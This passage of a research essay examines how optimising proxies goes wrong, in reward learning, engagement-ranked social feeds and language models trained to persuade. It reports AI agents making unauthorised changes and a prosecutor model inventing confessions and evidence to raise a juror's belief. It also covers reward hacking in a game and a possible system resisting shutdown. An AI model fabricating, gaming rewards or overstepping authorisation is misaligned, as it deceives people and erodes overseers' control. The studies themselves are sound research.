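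Compactness fails in that example, but a proxy can also find the best state when compactness holds. In a case Neth describes, the budget is $2^{x+3} + 2^y \le 20$, true utility is again $x + 2y$, and the proxy is $y$. Putting the whole budget into $y$ gives a true utility of about 7.2. Moving any of it to $x$ lowers that total, because even the first bit of $x$ uses too much of the budget to be worth the loss of $y$.

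Leaving an attribute out is safe if the best outcome has the minimum of it anyway. This is most likely for narrow tasks, where the developers can list what matters and the omitted attributes are trivial. It will rarely be true of accuracy in a service that people use to find things out. Omission can also do little harm if the attribute can't fall far, or if optimisation stops while the system is still drawing on spare resources.

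### Holding everything else fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simplest remedy is to forbid the system from changing any attribute that the proxy leaves out. Any increase in the proxy then increases true utility by the same amount, as long as the proxy values the attributes it does include correctly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) shows that including every attribute isn't enough if the proxy gets the trade-offs wrong. In Neth's example, the service would keep its accuracy at 3 and raise appeal to 3.58, for a true utility of 6.58. If it started from (2,2), its true utility would reach 6. Both results are below the optimum because the restriction also stops the system from improving accuracy.

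The system has to protect things nobody has listed, and two sets of tests from October 2026 suggest that AI agents are still poor at this. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and looked for changes that the user hadn't authorised. The agents made such changes in 15.2 per cent of runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs in which they achieved their goal. Ambiguous instructions made unauthorised changes more likely, but the rate was still 8.4 per cent on tasks that contained a trap and no ambiguity.

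*AM-Bench* (2026) removed different kinds of information from agents' instructions. Agents respected the task's constraints in more than 90 per cent of runs when details of the goal or the context were missing, but in only 4.7 per cent when the constraints themselves were missing. In 77.5 per cent of the runs with missing constraints, they completed the task but broke the constraints. Some of these failures are unsurprising, because an agent can't obey a rule it has no way of guessing, but a system that has to hold unmentioned attributes fixed is in the same position. Neither set of tests trained the agents on a proxy, so the results show how weak the protection is initially but don't measure how much optimisation pressure weakens it further.

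### Changing the proxy along the way

The other remedy is to let people replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the system off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that this alone guarantees nothing. In the worst case, the system could destroy a huge amount of accuracy for a tiny gain in appeal before anyone could react, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

They therefore assume an *efficient* system, which lowers an unmentioned attribute only if it needs the resources for the proxy. At each step, people choose a proxy made of the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivities, where more budget would do the most good. Near the current state, any gain in this proxy is also a gain in true utility. If the system moves slowly enough for people to keep up, they can repeat the process and improve the outcome each time, until the top $J + 1$ attributes have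 equal sensitivities.

Suppose the service has reached an appeal of 4 and an accuracy of 2. Accuracy now has the higher sensitivity, so the developers make it the proxy, and the system trades appeal for accuracy. They have to stop when both are about 3.32. Otherwise, the system will continue to an accuracy of 4.25 and produce answers that nobody wants to read.

Neither remedy alone is certain to reach the best state when there are many attributes, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining them does. At each step, the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds all the others fixed.

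Neth replies that people use a proxy because they lack the measurements these procedures require. To find the most sensitive attributes, someone has to measure every attribute and know how much each contributes to true utility. Anyone who could do that could probably optimise true utility directly.

Neth suggests a less demanding approach called *chill optimisation*, in which people build the best proxy they can, optimise it until things start to get worse, then stop and try to build a better one. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell, because harm may take time to appear or have other causes, and a system might also resist being switched off. Declines caused by misinformation are particularly hard to detect, since people who believe a false answer don't notice that anything has got worse.

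In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) report the closest experimental test of changing the proxy. They ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, each time collecting new preferences between the latest model's answers and retraining the reward model. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model supplied the preferences instead of human raters.

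After one round, gold reward collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. With four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence, as long as each round started from the base policy. Models that continued from an over-optimised policy often failed to recover. Training the reward model on preferences from all rounds together gave the best results. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

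This result gives some support to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general idea, but the experiment was easier than the real problem because the simulated raters judged every new answer by the gold standard itself. Each round therefore supplied correct information about whatever the reward model had missed. Human raters who can't tell whether an answer is true would repeat the same omission in every round.

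### A dilemma for decision theory

Neth draws a more general conclusion about decision theory, which recommends maximising a utility function but doesn't supply one. A *broad* utility function, which covers everything that matters, is too complicated to write down. A *narrow* one, such as money or a test score, is usable but leaves things out, so maximising it will eventually do harm if Actual Balance holds.

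Standard theorems show that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms already acts as if they were maximising a utility function. One axiom, for example, requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A defender could reply that, given these theorems, nobody has to write down a utility function. Neth answers that obeying the axioms makes a person or machine consistent but doesn't make its aims good. An AI system that maximises appeal, however much truth it sacrifices, could satisfy all the axioms.

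Neth concludes that decision procedures that maximise a measure, including cost-benefit analysis and the metrics used in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources), are often self-defeating in the long run. This is too pessimistic about most everyday uses. A government that compares three routes for a railway isn't searching the whole space of possible states, and none of the routes is likely to minimise everything the analysis left out. The argument is stronger when a system can search very widely and keep going, as AI training often does. This fits Neth's own advice, which allows for proxies that people replace or don't optimise too hard.

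### Treating means as ends

A proxy that leaves nothing out can also fail badly if it slightly overvalues something useful. People often value a step because of what it leads to. If a system learns that the step is valuable in itself, it may repeat the step forever and never reach the goal.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show this with an environment that has only three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. It leads to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where the system can stay or move on. Moving on leads to the goal, which pays a large reward $M$ and then sends the system back to the common state. The best policy always tries to move, and its average reward per step is

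$$\frac{\epsilon (M - 1)}{1 + 2\epsilon}$$

If $M$ is 100 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, this comes to about 0.97. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Under this proxy, a system that stays in the intermediate state collects 5 at every step, while one that keeps returning to the goal averages about 1.03. Staying is the best policy for the proxy, but its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. With these numbers, any proxy reward above about 0.99 for the intermediate state causes this failure.

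The standard way of learning rewards from human choices can produce this mistake. Suppose people compare two short clips of a system's behaviour and prefer the one that leaves it in a more promising position. The method assumes they are judging only what happened in the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single step, the learned reward is the *value* of each state, which includes all the rewards people expect to follow from it. In the example, the intermediate state would score about 97, the goal about 99 and the common state 0. The system would again stay in the intermediate state. Longer clips reduce the confusion between means and ends but don't remove it.

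The failure requires a goal the system can't reach often and a useful step it can easily repeat. Both were present when researchers trained an agent on a learned reward in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to use a ladder to get to a key, and completing the level ended the game. The agent stayed on the ladder's top rung indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. An AI trained on therapists' preferences might learn to value the short exercises themselves and keep setting them, because a cured patient would leave and bring in no more reward. A research assistant that got credit for consulting sources could similarly keep looking up sources and put off answering.

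The theorem covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues say that learned rewards in real systems are unlikely to be such a neat mixture of means and ends. The problem also requires a system that acts over many steps, so it matters more for agents and long conversations than for single answers. Designers who write a reward by hand can avoid it with a 1999 technique that rewards progress without changing which policy is best. The system gains reward for moving closer to the goal and loses the same amount for moving back, so going round in circles produces no net reward. A reward model learned from human choices has no built-in rule that makes these gains and losses cancel.

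## Feeds ranked by engagement

Around 42 million people use X, formerly Twitter, each day. Together they write about 400 million posts a day, but each person reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. Software therefore has to choose which ones to show. The company wants people to keep using the site, but that goal is too broad to determine which of two posts to show someone next. Platforms instead predict *engagement*, which includes whether the person will click, like, reply or share, and how long they will watch. A false post can score as well as a true one on all of these measures.

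### How a feed picks a post

X published most of its ranking code in March 2023. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe how it fills a user's feed:

1. The system collects about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows.
2. A simple model shortens the list.
3. A neural network predicts how likely the user is to like, repost or reply to each remaining post, among other reactions.
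4. A weighted sum turns the predictions into one score, and the posts with the highest scores go to the top.

If $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight, the score is

$$S = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

Twitter ranks posts using a neural network that predicts how each user will react to them. In 2023 the ranking formula gave a predicted reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. Users' reactions to the posts they see become training data for later versions of the network.

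The predictions are forecasts, but the weights are the company's judgement of how much each reaction is worth. This invented example gives the reactions that the network expects from every 100 people who see a post, and the scores under three sets of weights:

| Post | Likes | Reposts | Replies | Score: likes only | Score: equal weights | Score: X's 2023 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate report on new voting rules | 8 | 1 | 1 | **8** | 10 | 18.5 |
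| False rumour that a polling station has closed | 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 6 | **11.5** | 14.75 |
| Insult aimed at the other party's voters | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | **43** |

The accurate report ranks first if only likes count, the rumour if all three reactions count equally, and the insult under X's weights. Even when the report ranks first, it does so by chance. Accuracy isn't one of the inputs, so a rumour with more likes would rank above it.

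A highly ranked post gets more views and therefore more reactions, which can keep it near the top. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) followed 10,000 posts on r/popular, a page of trending posts on the discussion site Reddit. A post with twice as many comments as another had about 92 per cent higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later. A larger share of toxic or deleted comments was also associated with slightly higher odds. These are correlations, and Reddit keeps its formula secret, so they don't prove that the ranking rewards toxic discussion.

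### When likes make up for missing replies

Li and Gao argue that the weighted sum itself helps unreliable sources. Liking or reposting takes one click, while replying or writing a quote post (a repost with a comment added) takes some reading and thought. A weighted sum makes the two kinds of reaction interchangeable at a fixed rate, which Li and Gao call *engagement fungibility*. Under the 2023 weights, 27 likes were worth one reply, so a post could score well on one-click reactions alone.

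Li and Gao tested the idea on 40.3 million posts about the US election, written between May and November 2024. Nobody had checked the claims in most of these posts, so they labelled posts by the websites they linked to. About 0.8 per cent linked to sites on a list of unreliable sources, and 1.4 per cent linked to mainstream news outlets. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 per cent of all replies, reposts and quotes on posts linking to unreliable sources, and 46 per cent on posts linking to mainstream outlets.

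To test the effect of a different scoring rule, Li and Gao built a smaller copy of X's ranker and simulated how posts spread. In the simulation, low-credibility posts received 22.1 per cent of the exposure, close to their 20.6 per cent share of real views. Li and Gao then ran 2,500 posts from each group through the simulation 100 times for each rule, keeping everything else the same.

Their proposed fix multiplies the usual score by a gate:

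$$S_{\text{gated}} = S \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_{\text{slow}} - \theta)/c}}$$

Here $S_{\text{slow}}$ is the part of the score that comes from predicted replies and quotes, $\theta$ is a threshold that the platform chooses, and $c$ sets how sharply the gate opens. A post at the threshold keeps half its score, and one well above it keeps nearly all. A post with many predicted likes but few predicted replies loses most of its score.

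With the gate's threshold at 2, low-credibility posts' share of exposure fell by about 8 per cent in relative terms, for example from 20 per cent to about 18.4 per cent. That exposure went to high-credibility posts, and the expected engagement per view rose. Changing the weights was much less effective. Li and Gao tried 2,083 sets of weights, and about three-quarters of them moved exposure towards low-credibility posts. Counting only replies and quotes produced 7 per cent of the gate's effect. X cut the weight on replies from 13.5 to 5 in 2026, but in the simulation this made no significant difference to the balance between low- and high-credibility posts.

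Li and Gao's data don't show the overall advantage for misinformation on X that the paper's title assumes. High-credibility posts drew more total engagement, and low-credibility posts received about a third as many views on average. Li and Gao describe the gate as narrowing a gap between the groups, but it extends a lead that credible sources already had. The advantage they identify for misinformation is relative to a feed that requires thoughtful replies.

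The benefit to users might also be smaller than the simulation suggests. The gate left the top 10 per cent of posts unchanged and mostly reordered those in the middle. Li and Gao consider this an advantage because it protects engagement. But the simulation gives mid-ranked posts exposure in proportion to their scores, while a real user sees only a small part of the candidate list. Someone who reads just the top of the feed might notice little change.

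The gate also fails to pick out false claims. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts without knowing how credible the linked sites were, and the gate demoted the misleading posts slightly less than the others. They found the same pattern in 851 posts with Community Notes, the fact-checking notes that X users write. The misleading posts didn't depend especially on instant reactions. Li and Gao could demote them by adding a text classifier trained on the rated claims, but this gives the ranker information about content that engagement predictions don't supply.

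### What people react to and what they want

One possible reason for this failure is that people reply to posts they think are wrong. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and measured which values the posts in their feeds expressed. Users' values tended to match those of the accounts they followed (average correlation 0.30) but correlated negatively with the values that the ranking favoured (average correlation −0.15).

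People's likes and reposts matched their stated values fairly well. Their replies barely matched those values, and Democrats' replies went slightly against them. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which users argue with posts they dislike, the ranker learns to predict more replies, and it then shows those users more similar posts. The evidence on individual reactions is limited to 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and nobody has tested the loop directly. If it exists, a gate that rewards replies could strengthen it.

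In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked users whether they wanted the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose for them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one.

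The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). They also made readers feel worse about that side (0.17). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

Twitter had found in its own tests that ranking kept people on the site longer, so by the company's measure the ranked feed was better. Compared with the chronological feed, the participants rated its tweets very slightly higher overall (0.06 standard deviations) but its political tweets lower (0.18). For political content, then, ranking by engagement moved the feed away from what users said they wanted. The comparison covers only two feeds, so it can't show at what point stronger optimisation for engagement starts to do harm. Milli and colleagues also didn't check whether the tweets were true.

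Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's tweets by how much that person said they wanted to see them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it removed tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. What people say they want is therefore an imperfect proxy too, although the study had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement.

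### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour *meaningful social interactions*. The new ranking gave more weight to comments, shares and reactions, and less to interactions with strangers and small pages.

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. One scoring scheme gave a post 1 point for a like, 5 for a plain reshare and 30 for a substantial comment. Facebook's researchers had warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now did better. They had also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Staff proposed that Facebook stop boosting posts that its system predicted long chains of people would reshare. Facebook did this for political and health content, but according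 to one memo Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, didn't want to extend the change if it reduced engagement much.

Facebook replied that a ranking change wasn't the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades before social media. It also said that people will exploit any optimised system, and that it had a team to deal with this. The reply doesn't contradict the documents, which were mostly about what the feed showed and what publishers wrote. Even if misinformation is common among reshares, the documents don't show how much of it people would have seen under the old ranking.

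In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) interpret the 2018 change as a larger reward for active engagement combined with more personalised rankings. They tested that combination on a small news site of their own.

They first measured how people behave when the ranking doesn't respond to them. Each of 432 Americans saw ten articles about the same event in random order, from outlets across the political spectrum, then clicked on one and said whether they would like or share it. Moving an article up one place raised its chance of a click by about 9 per cent, so an article got roughly twice as many clicks at the top as at the bottom. People preferred articles from their own side. Those with strong political views said they would like or share about half of the articles they opened,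 compared with 30 to 40 per cent for everyone else.

In D'Ignazi and colleagues' main experiment, 1,534 people used rankings that changed as they clicked. In the neutral version, each click gave an article one point and everyone saw the same list. In the engagement version, a like or share added another 100 points, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers each had their own list. Each version ran three times on each of four topics, with about 250 readers per run.

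When articles were ranked by engagement, left- and right-wing readers clicked about 20 per cent more often on extreme articles from their own side and 15 to 20 per cent less often on centrist ones. Centrist readers' choices didn't change significantly. People with strong views had supplied most of the likes and shares, which moved extreme articles up the list. More moderate readers on the same side then clicked on those articles because they were near the top.

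This is good evidence that the loop can work, because D'Ignazi and colleagues assigned people to the two versions at random. However, they changed the reward and the personalisation together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In their simulations, personalisation had the stronger effect on polarisation. Three runs per topic are also too few for a significant result when each run counts as one observation, although the pattern held when the researchers grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50. The experiment measured political extremism but not accuracy, and an article from an extreme outlet can be accurate.

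### The 2020 election experiments

The largest experiments on real feeds provide evidence against the claim that ranking by engagement increases misinformation. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, worked on them with outside academics before the 2020 US election. Meta couldn't block the results, but it helped shape the questions and methods. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes the project's independent observer, who praised the research's rigour but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the research's independence.

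*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on consenting Facebook and Instagram users. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual ranked feed.

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, as we would expect if the usual ranking held attention well. But they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, the share from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher than in the ranked feed, while the share of uncivil content was almost half as large. Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

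Facebook also demoted posts that its software classified as harmful, and it did so more aggressively than usual during the experiment. This result therefore doesn't necessarily suggest that engagement is a reasonable guide to reliability, as it would if Facebook ranked posts only by predicted engagement.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 emergency "break glass" changes around the election, which Guess and colleagues hadn't reported. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of all news views fell by about 24 per cent after election day. They argued that these temporary changes may account for much of the ranked feed's apparent advantage.

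A leaked memo by staff of the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 made twelve of the measures public. Jackson, who wrote *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (2024), co-wrote the memo. Some measures reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the software's estimate of how likely it was to break the rules, so a post with an estimated 70 per cent chance of being hate speech would lose 70 per cent of its reach. Another demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud. Facebook withdrew this measure on 30 November, brought it back after the attack and ended it again in late January. Others demoted publishers with low ratings for news quality, or people who repeatedly shared claims that fact-checkers had rated false.

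The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures cut that share by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, a rough calculation puts the share under ordinary ranking about 22 per cent below that of the chronological feed. The actual remainder would be larger, because the experiment began 40 days before the election and Facebook withdrew some measures before the experiment ended. The measures could explain the whole difference only if they had cut the share by 41 per cent for the full three months.

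This can't settle the dispute. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge in false election claims may have hidden part of the measures' effect. Most of the 63 changes also remain secret. Guess and colleagues stand by their results, and they did warn in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different ones. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique, objects that none of the original papers from the partnership explicitly mentioned the emergency changes.

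The experiment compared a chronological feed with engagement ranking plus penalties for suspect content, so it can't be used to determine what engagement ranking would do without the penalties. The drop after the election suggests that Meta could reduce exposure to untrustworthy sources when it chose to. Bagchi and colleagues cite internal documents and interviews in which some employees said the company gave up the safeguards for growth. Jackson reports that Facebook dropped some restrictions on groups after an internal study found that the restrictions reduced harm but greatly slowed the groups' growth.

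### Ranking, users and publishers

The evidence that engagement ranking promotes hostility is fairly strong. Milli and colleagues found more anger and partisan hostility in Twitter's ranked feed than in a chronological one. Guess and colleagues found more incivility in Facebook's ranked feed. Both studies compared the two kinds of feed directly, on platforms with different users and algorithms.

There is no comparable evidence that ranking by engagement increases exposure to misinformation. In the Facebook experiment, the ranked feed contained less content from untrustworthy sources, and in Li and Gao's data from X, untrustworthy sources got fewer views than credible ones. The feedback loop that D'Ignazi and colleagues demonstrated could spread false stories if those stories attract the most committed partisans, but they didn't test this.

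*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* traced about a billion posts that Americans reshared on Facebook between July 2020 and February 2021. Misinformation spread through long chains from person to person, while other posts spread mainly from pages with many followers. It spread more slowly than other content but still reached millions of people. About 1 per cent of users made most of the misinformation reshares, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *A New Study Uncovers How Information Spread on Facebook*. This was partly because Facebook's moderation rules were aimed mostly at pages and groups and restricted individual users less. The spread of misinformation fell dramatically during the strictest periods of moderation around the election.

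The platform still contributed somewhat to these chains by providing the reshare button and ranking the reshared posts. In another of the 2020 experiments, researchers removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. Iyer reports that those users saw less content from untrustworthy sources but also less political news, and there were signs that they knew less about current events. Their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

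Most people also see little of this material. *What Do People Actually See on Facebook in the US?* (Schultz, 2020) gives Facebook's estimate that politics of any kind made up about 6 per cent of what Americans saw on the platform that year. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, found that the average user saw relatively little from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, and that a small part of the audience saw most of that content. When they cut exposure to these sources by about 70 per cent for several months, they found no measurable effect on any of the many attitudes and beliefs they studied, even among people who had previously seen a lot.

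Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* describes a ten-day experiment on X during the 2024 campaign, in which researchers used a browser extension to change the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. Polarisation rose when people saw more posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, and fell when they saw fewer. The Facebook experiments involved a different platform, year and kind of content, so the results may not conflict. Together, they give more reason to worry about hostility, which engagement ranking has been shown to promote, than about the effect of untrustworthy sources on the average user's beliefs.

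Experiments on individual users can miss what ranking does to publishers. Munger, a political scientist, argues that the people and companies who produce content respond to the numbers platforms give them, and that we should expect the larger effects there. Facebook's internal warnings about publishers turning to outrage fit this argument, and that behaviour would be a case of the adversarial failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's list. The 2020 experiments couldn't detect such a change because people with a chronological feed were still reading posts by publishers who wrote for a ranked one.

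## Models trained to persuade or win an audience

A language model can write messages itself, whereas a feed ranks posts that people wrote. Developers can train the model on how much its messages change readers' beliefs or choices, which makes that change the proxy. For example, a campaign may want voters to support a policy, and a shop may want customers to choose its product.

The simplest version is *belief shift*, the listener's confidence in a claim after the conversation minus their confidence before it:

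$$\mu_T - \mu_0$$

This formula doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a house has a garage, and one message from the seller's chatbot raises this to 90 per cent. The belief shift is 0.4 whether or not the garage exists. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring *belief misalignment* instead, which is how much further from the facts the listener ends up. The same message scores −0.4 if there is a garage and +0.4 if there isn't. Of the five measures the paper compares, this one agreed best with human ratings of how deceptive a conversation was, but it works only where someone already knows the facts.

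A large average shift in listeners' beliefs should arouse suspicion. If listeners start with well-judged beliefs, reason correctly and understand how the speaker chooses what to say, their beliefs will not change on average, because weak arguments and revealing omissions lower their confidence as much as strong arguments raise it. A large average shift therefore means that either the listeners started out wrong or they trust the speaker too much.

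### A prosecutor rewarded for belief shift

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used belief shift to train models on criminal trials heard at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each game comes with a fixed list of evidence from a real trial, so a checker can tell whether the model has made something up. The prosecutor is a small language model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, and a larger one plays the juror. Wei and colleagues trained on 1,121 games and kept 100 for testing. A game runs as follows:

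1. The prosecutor reads the evidence, which the juror can't see. Its instructions say to seek a conviction and to be honest.
2. The prosecutor makes an argument, and the juror answers with a probability that the defendant is guilty. This happens three times.
3. The reward is the juror's final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for using the right format.
4. The prosecutor makes several attempts at each case, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

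A neutral juror started at 50 per cent belief, and a stubborn juror started at 10 per cent with instructions to demand overwhelming proof. Before training, the average belief shift against the stubborn juror was 0.49 for Qwen3-4B and 0.37 for Qwen3-8B. After 100 training steps, both models reached 0.86, close to the maximum possible shift of 0.9.

Over the same 100 steps, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Wei and colleagues counted only specific, checkable fabrications, such as a named witness, a document or a date that was not in the evidence. At the end of training, nearly every game against the stubborn juror contained at least one fabrication, compared with 73 per cent of games against the neutral juror.

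In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first argument, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45 per cent and noted that there was no eyewitness and no confession. The same gap appeared in the model's written reasoning. The model then cited a supposed note in one defendant's handwriting that read "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed." It also described surveillance video from a public house, timed to the minute, although the trial took place no later than 1913, before such video existed. In a forgery case, the juror was already at 92 per cent before the last round, but the model still added a forensic examiner, bank records and a recorded confession, and numbered them as if they were in the case file.

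The trained models also fabricated more in two tasks they hadn't trained on, persuading a buyer to view a house and giving nutrition advice.

### Why invented evidence pays

The juror's task shows how much pressure there is to invent evidence. A juror who thinks guilt is 10 per cent likely gives odds of 1 to 9. Moving that juror to 59 per cent, where the untrained Qwen3-4B ended on average, takes evidence about 13 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. For 96 per cent, the trained model's average, the ratio must be about 216. Arguing more clearly and selecting evidence better can bring out the strength of a case file but can't add to it. An invented confession can supply the rest, and a language model can write one as easily as it can accurately summarise a real exhibit.

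Training then compares several attempts at the same case. If the real evidence is weak, the honest attempts will all get similar, modest rewards, and an attempt that invents a confession will get a higher one. This would explain why fabrication was more common against the juror who was harder to persuade.

The set-up made lying unusually easy. Wei and colleagues told the juror that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that anything it presented was true, and there was no defence lawyer to object. Real courts trust prosecutors much less, but someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may be in much the same position as this juror.

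Wei and colleagues sorted persuasion into 42 strategies, 31 acceptable and 11 not, and examined which were associated with a higher final belief in the juror across 8,800 games, after adjusting for the strength of the case and the instructions. Distorting real evidence, inventing evidence and telling the juror what probability to hold had some of the strongest associations. Logical appeal and anchoring, in which the speaker offers an early reference point for later judgements, were also associated with higher belief. The reward did not distinguish between these strategies, so training could settle on whichever was easiest to find.

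### Did the model know?

A model that invents a claim might know that the evidence doesn't support it, or it might fail to notice. To find out which, Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from three stages of training and asked the models whether each claim was a true fact about the case. In one version of the test, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, the judge interrupted the model partway through the trial to ask the question and required a truthful answer.

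Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, which fits the examples above. But when given the same set of claims, models from later in training accepted more of them as true. Models also made more mistakes when the question came in the middle of the trial.

Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrications are deception and others are hallucination, where the model doesn't recognise that its claim is unsupported. The test that shows the model only the evidence supports this well. The courtroom version is harder to interpret, because a model that vouches for its false claim in front of the judge may be keeping up the lie. A correct answer isn't conclusive either, because a model that can reject a claim when asked about it may not have checked it while writing the argument.

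### What reduced the fabrication

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies against the stubborn juror:

- **Instructions.** They gave the model definitions of all 42 strategies and forbade the 11 bad ones. This cut the number of forbidden strategies per game by 6 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 14 per cent for Qwen3-8B before training on belief shift. The benefit faded during training. In some games the model's reasoning correctly noted which strategies were off limits, and its argument used them anyway.
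- **Clean examples.** They first trained the model on 614 games with no forbidden strategies. Examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, cut the initial rate by 45 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 16 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Training on belief shift eroded this too.
- **A penalty.** They subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden strategy that an AI judge found in a game. After 200 steps, the number of forbidden strategies had fallen by 57 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 55 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's examples increased the reductions to 72 and 61 per cent.
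- **Practice at spotting fabrications.** This made the models almost perfect at recognising false claims but barely changed how often they used forbidden strategies.

The penalty worked because it changed what the training rewarded, but it also reduced the gain in persuasiveness. Belief shift rose by only about 27 per cent with the penalty alone, and by 31 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 49 per cent for Qwen3-8B with the examples added. Without a penalty, it had risen by about 76 and 132 per cent.

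Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, such as dictating the juror's belief, with less in false or distorted evidence. One possible reason is that the judge marked each strategy only as present or absent, so a model that had invented one exhibit received no further penalty for inventing five more.

The penalty is itself a proxy, since a model can learn to avoid whatever the AI judge notices. The same model also served as judge and juror and measured the results. Human reviewers checked the judge's verdicts on 30 games, some of them played by models trained with the penalty, and agreed with 95 per cent of the verdicts, so there is no sign that most of the improvement is false. The results were also similar with a different model as the juror. But every juror was a language model, and the largest prosecutor was Qwen3-14B, which is small by current standards.

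### Competing for simulated customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write messages that an audience would pick over a competing message. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, each of whom read two messages and picked one.

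El and Zou used two training methods. *Rejection fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred and discards the other one. *Text feedback* also does this and trains the model to predict what each audience member said about the two messages. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles.

In this table, a win rate of 50 per cent means the trained model did no better than the untrained one. The last three columns give the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged for misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

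| Task and model | Win rate: rejection fine-tuning | Win rate: text feedback | Flagged: untrained | Flagged: rejection fine-tuning | Flagged: text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1 | 50.5 | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3 | 55.9 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4 | 53.0 | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2 | 54.9 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4 | 57.5 | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
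| Social media, Llama | 52.8 | 52.4 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
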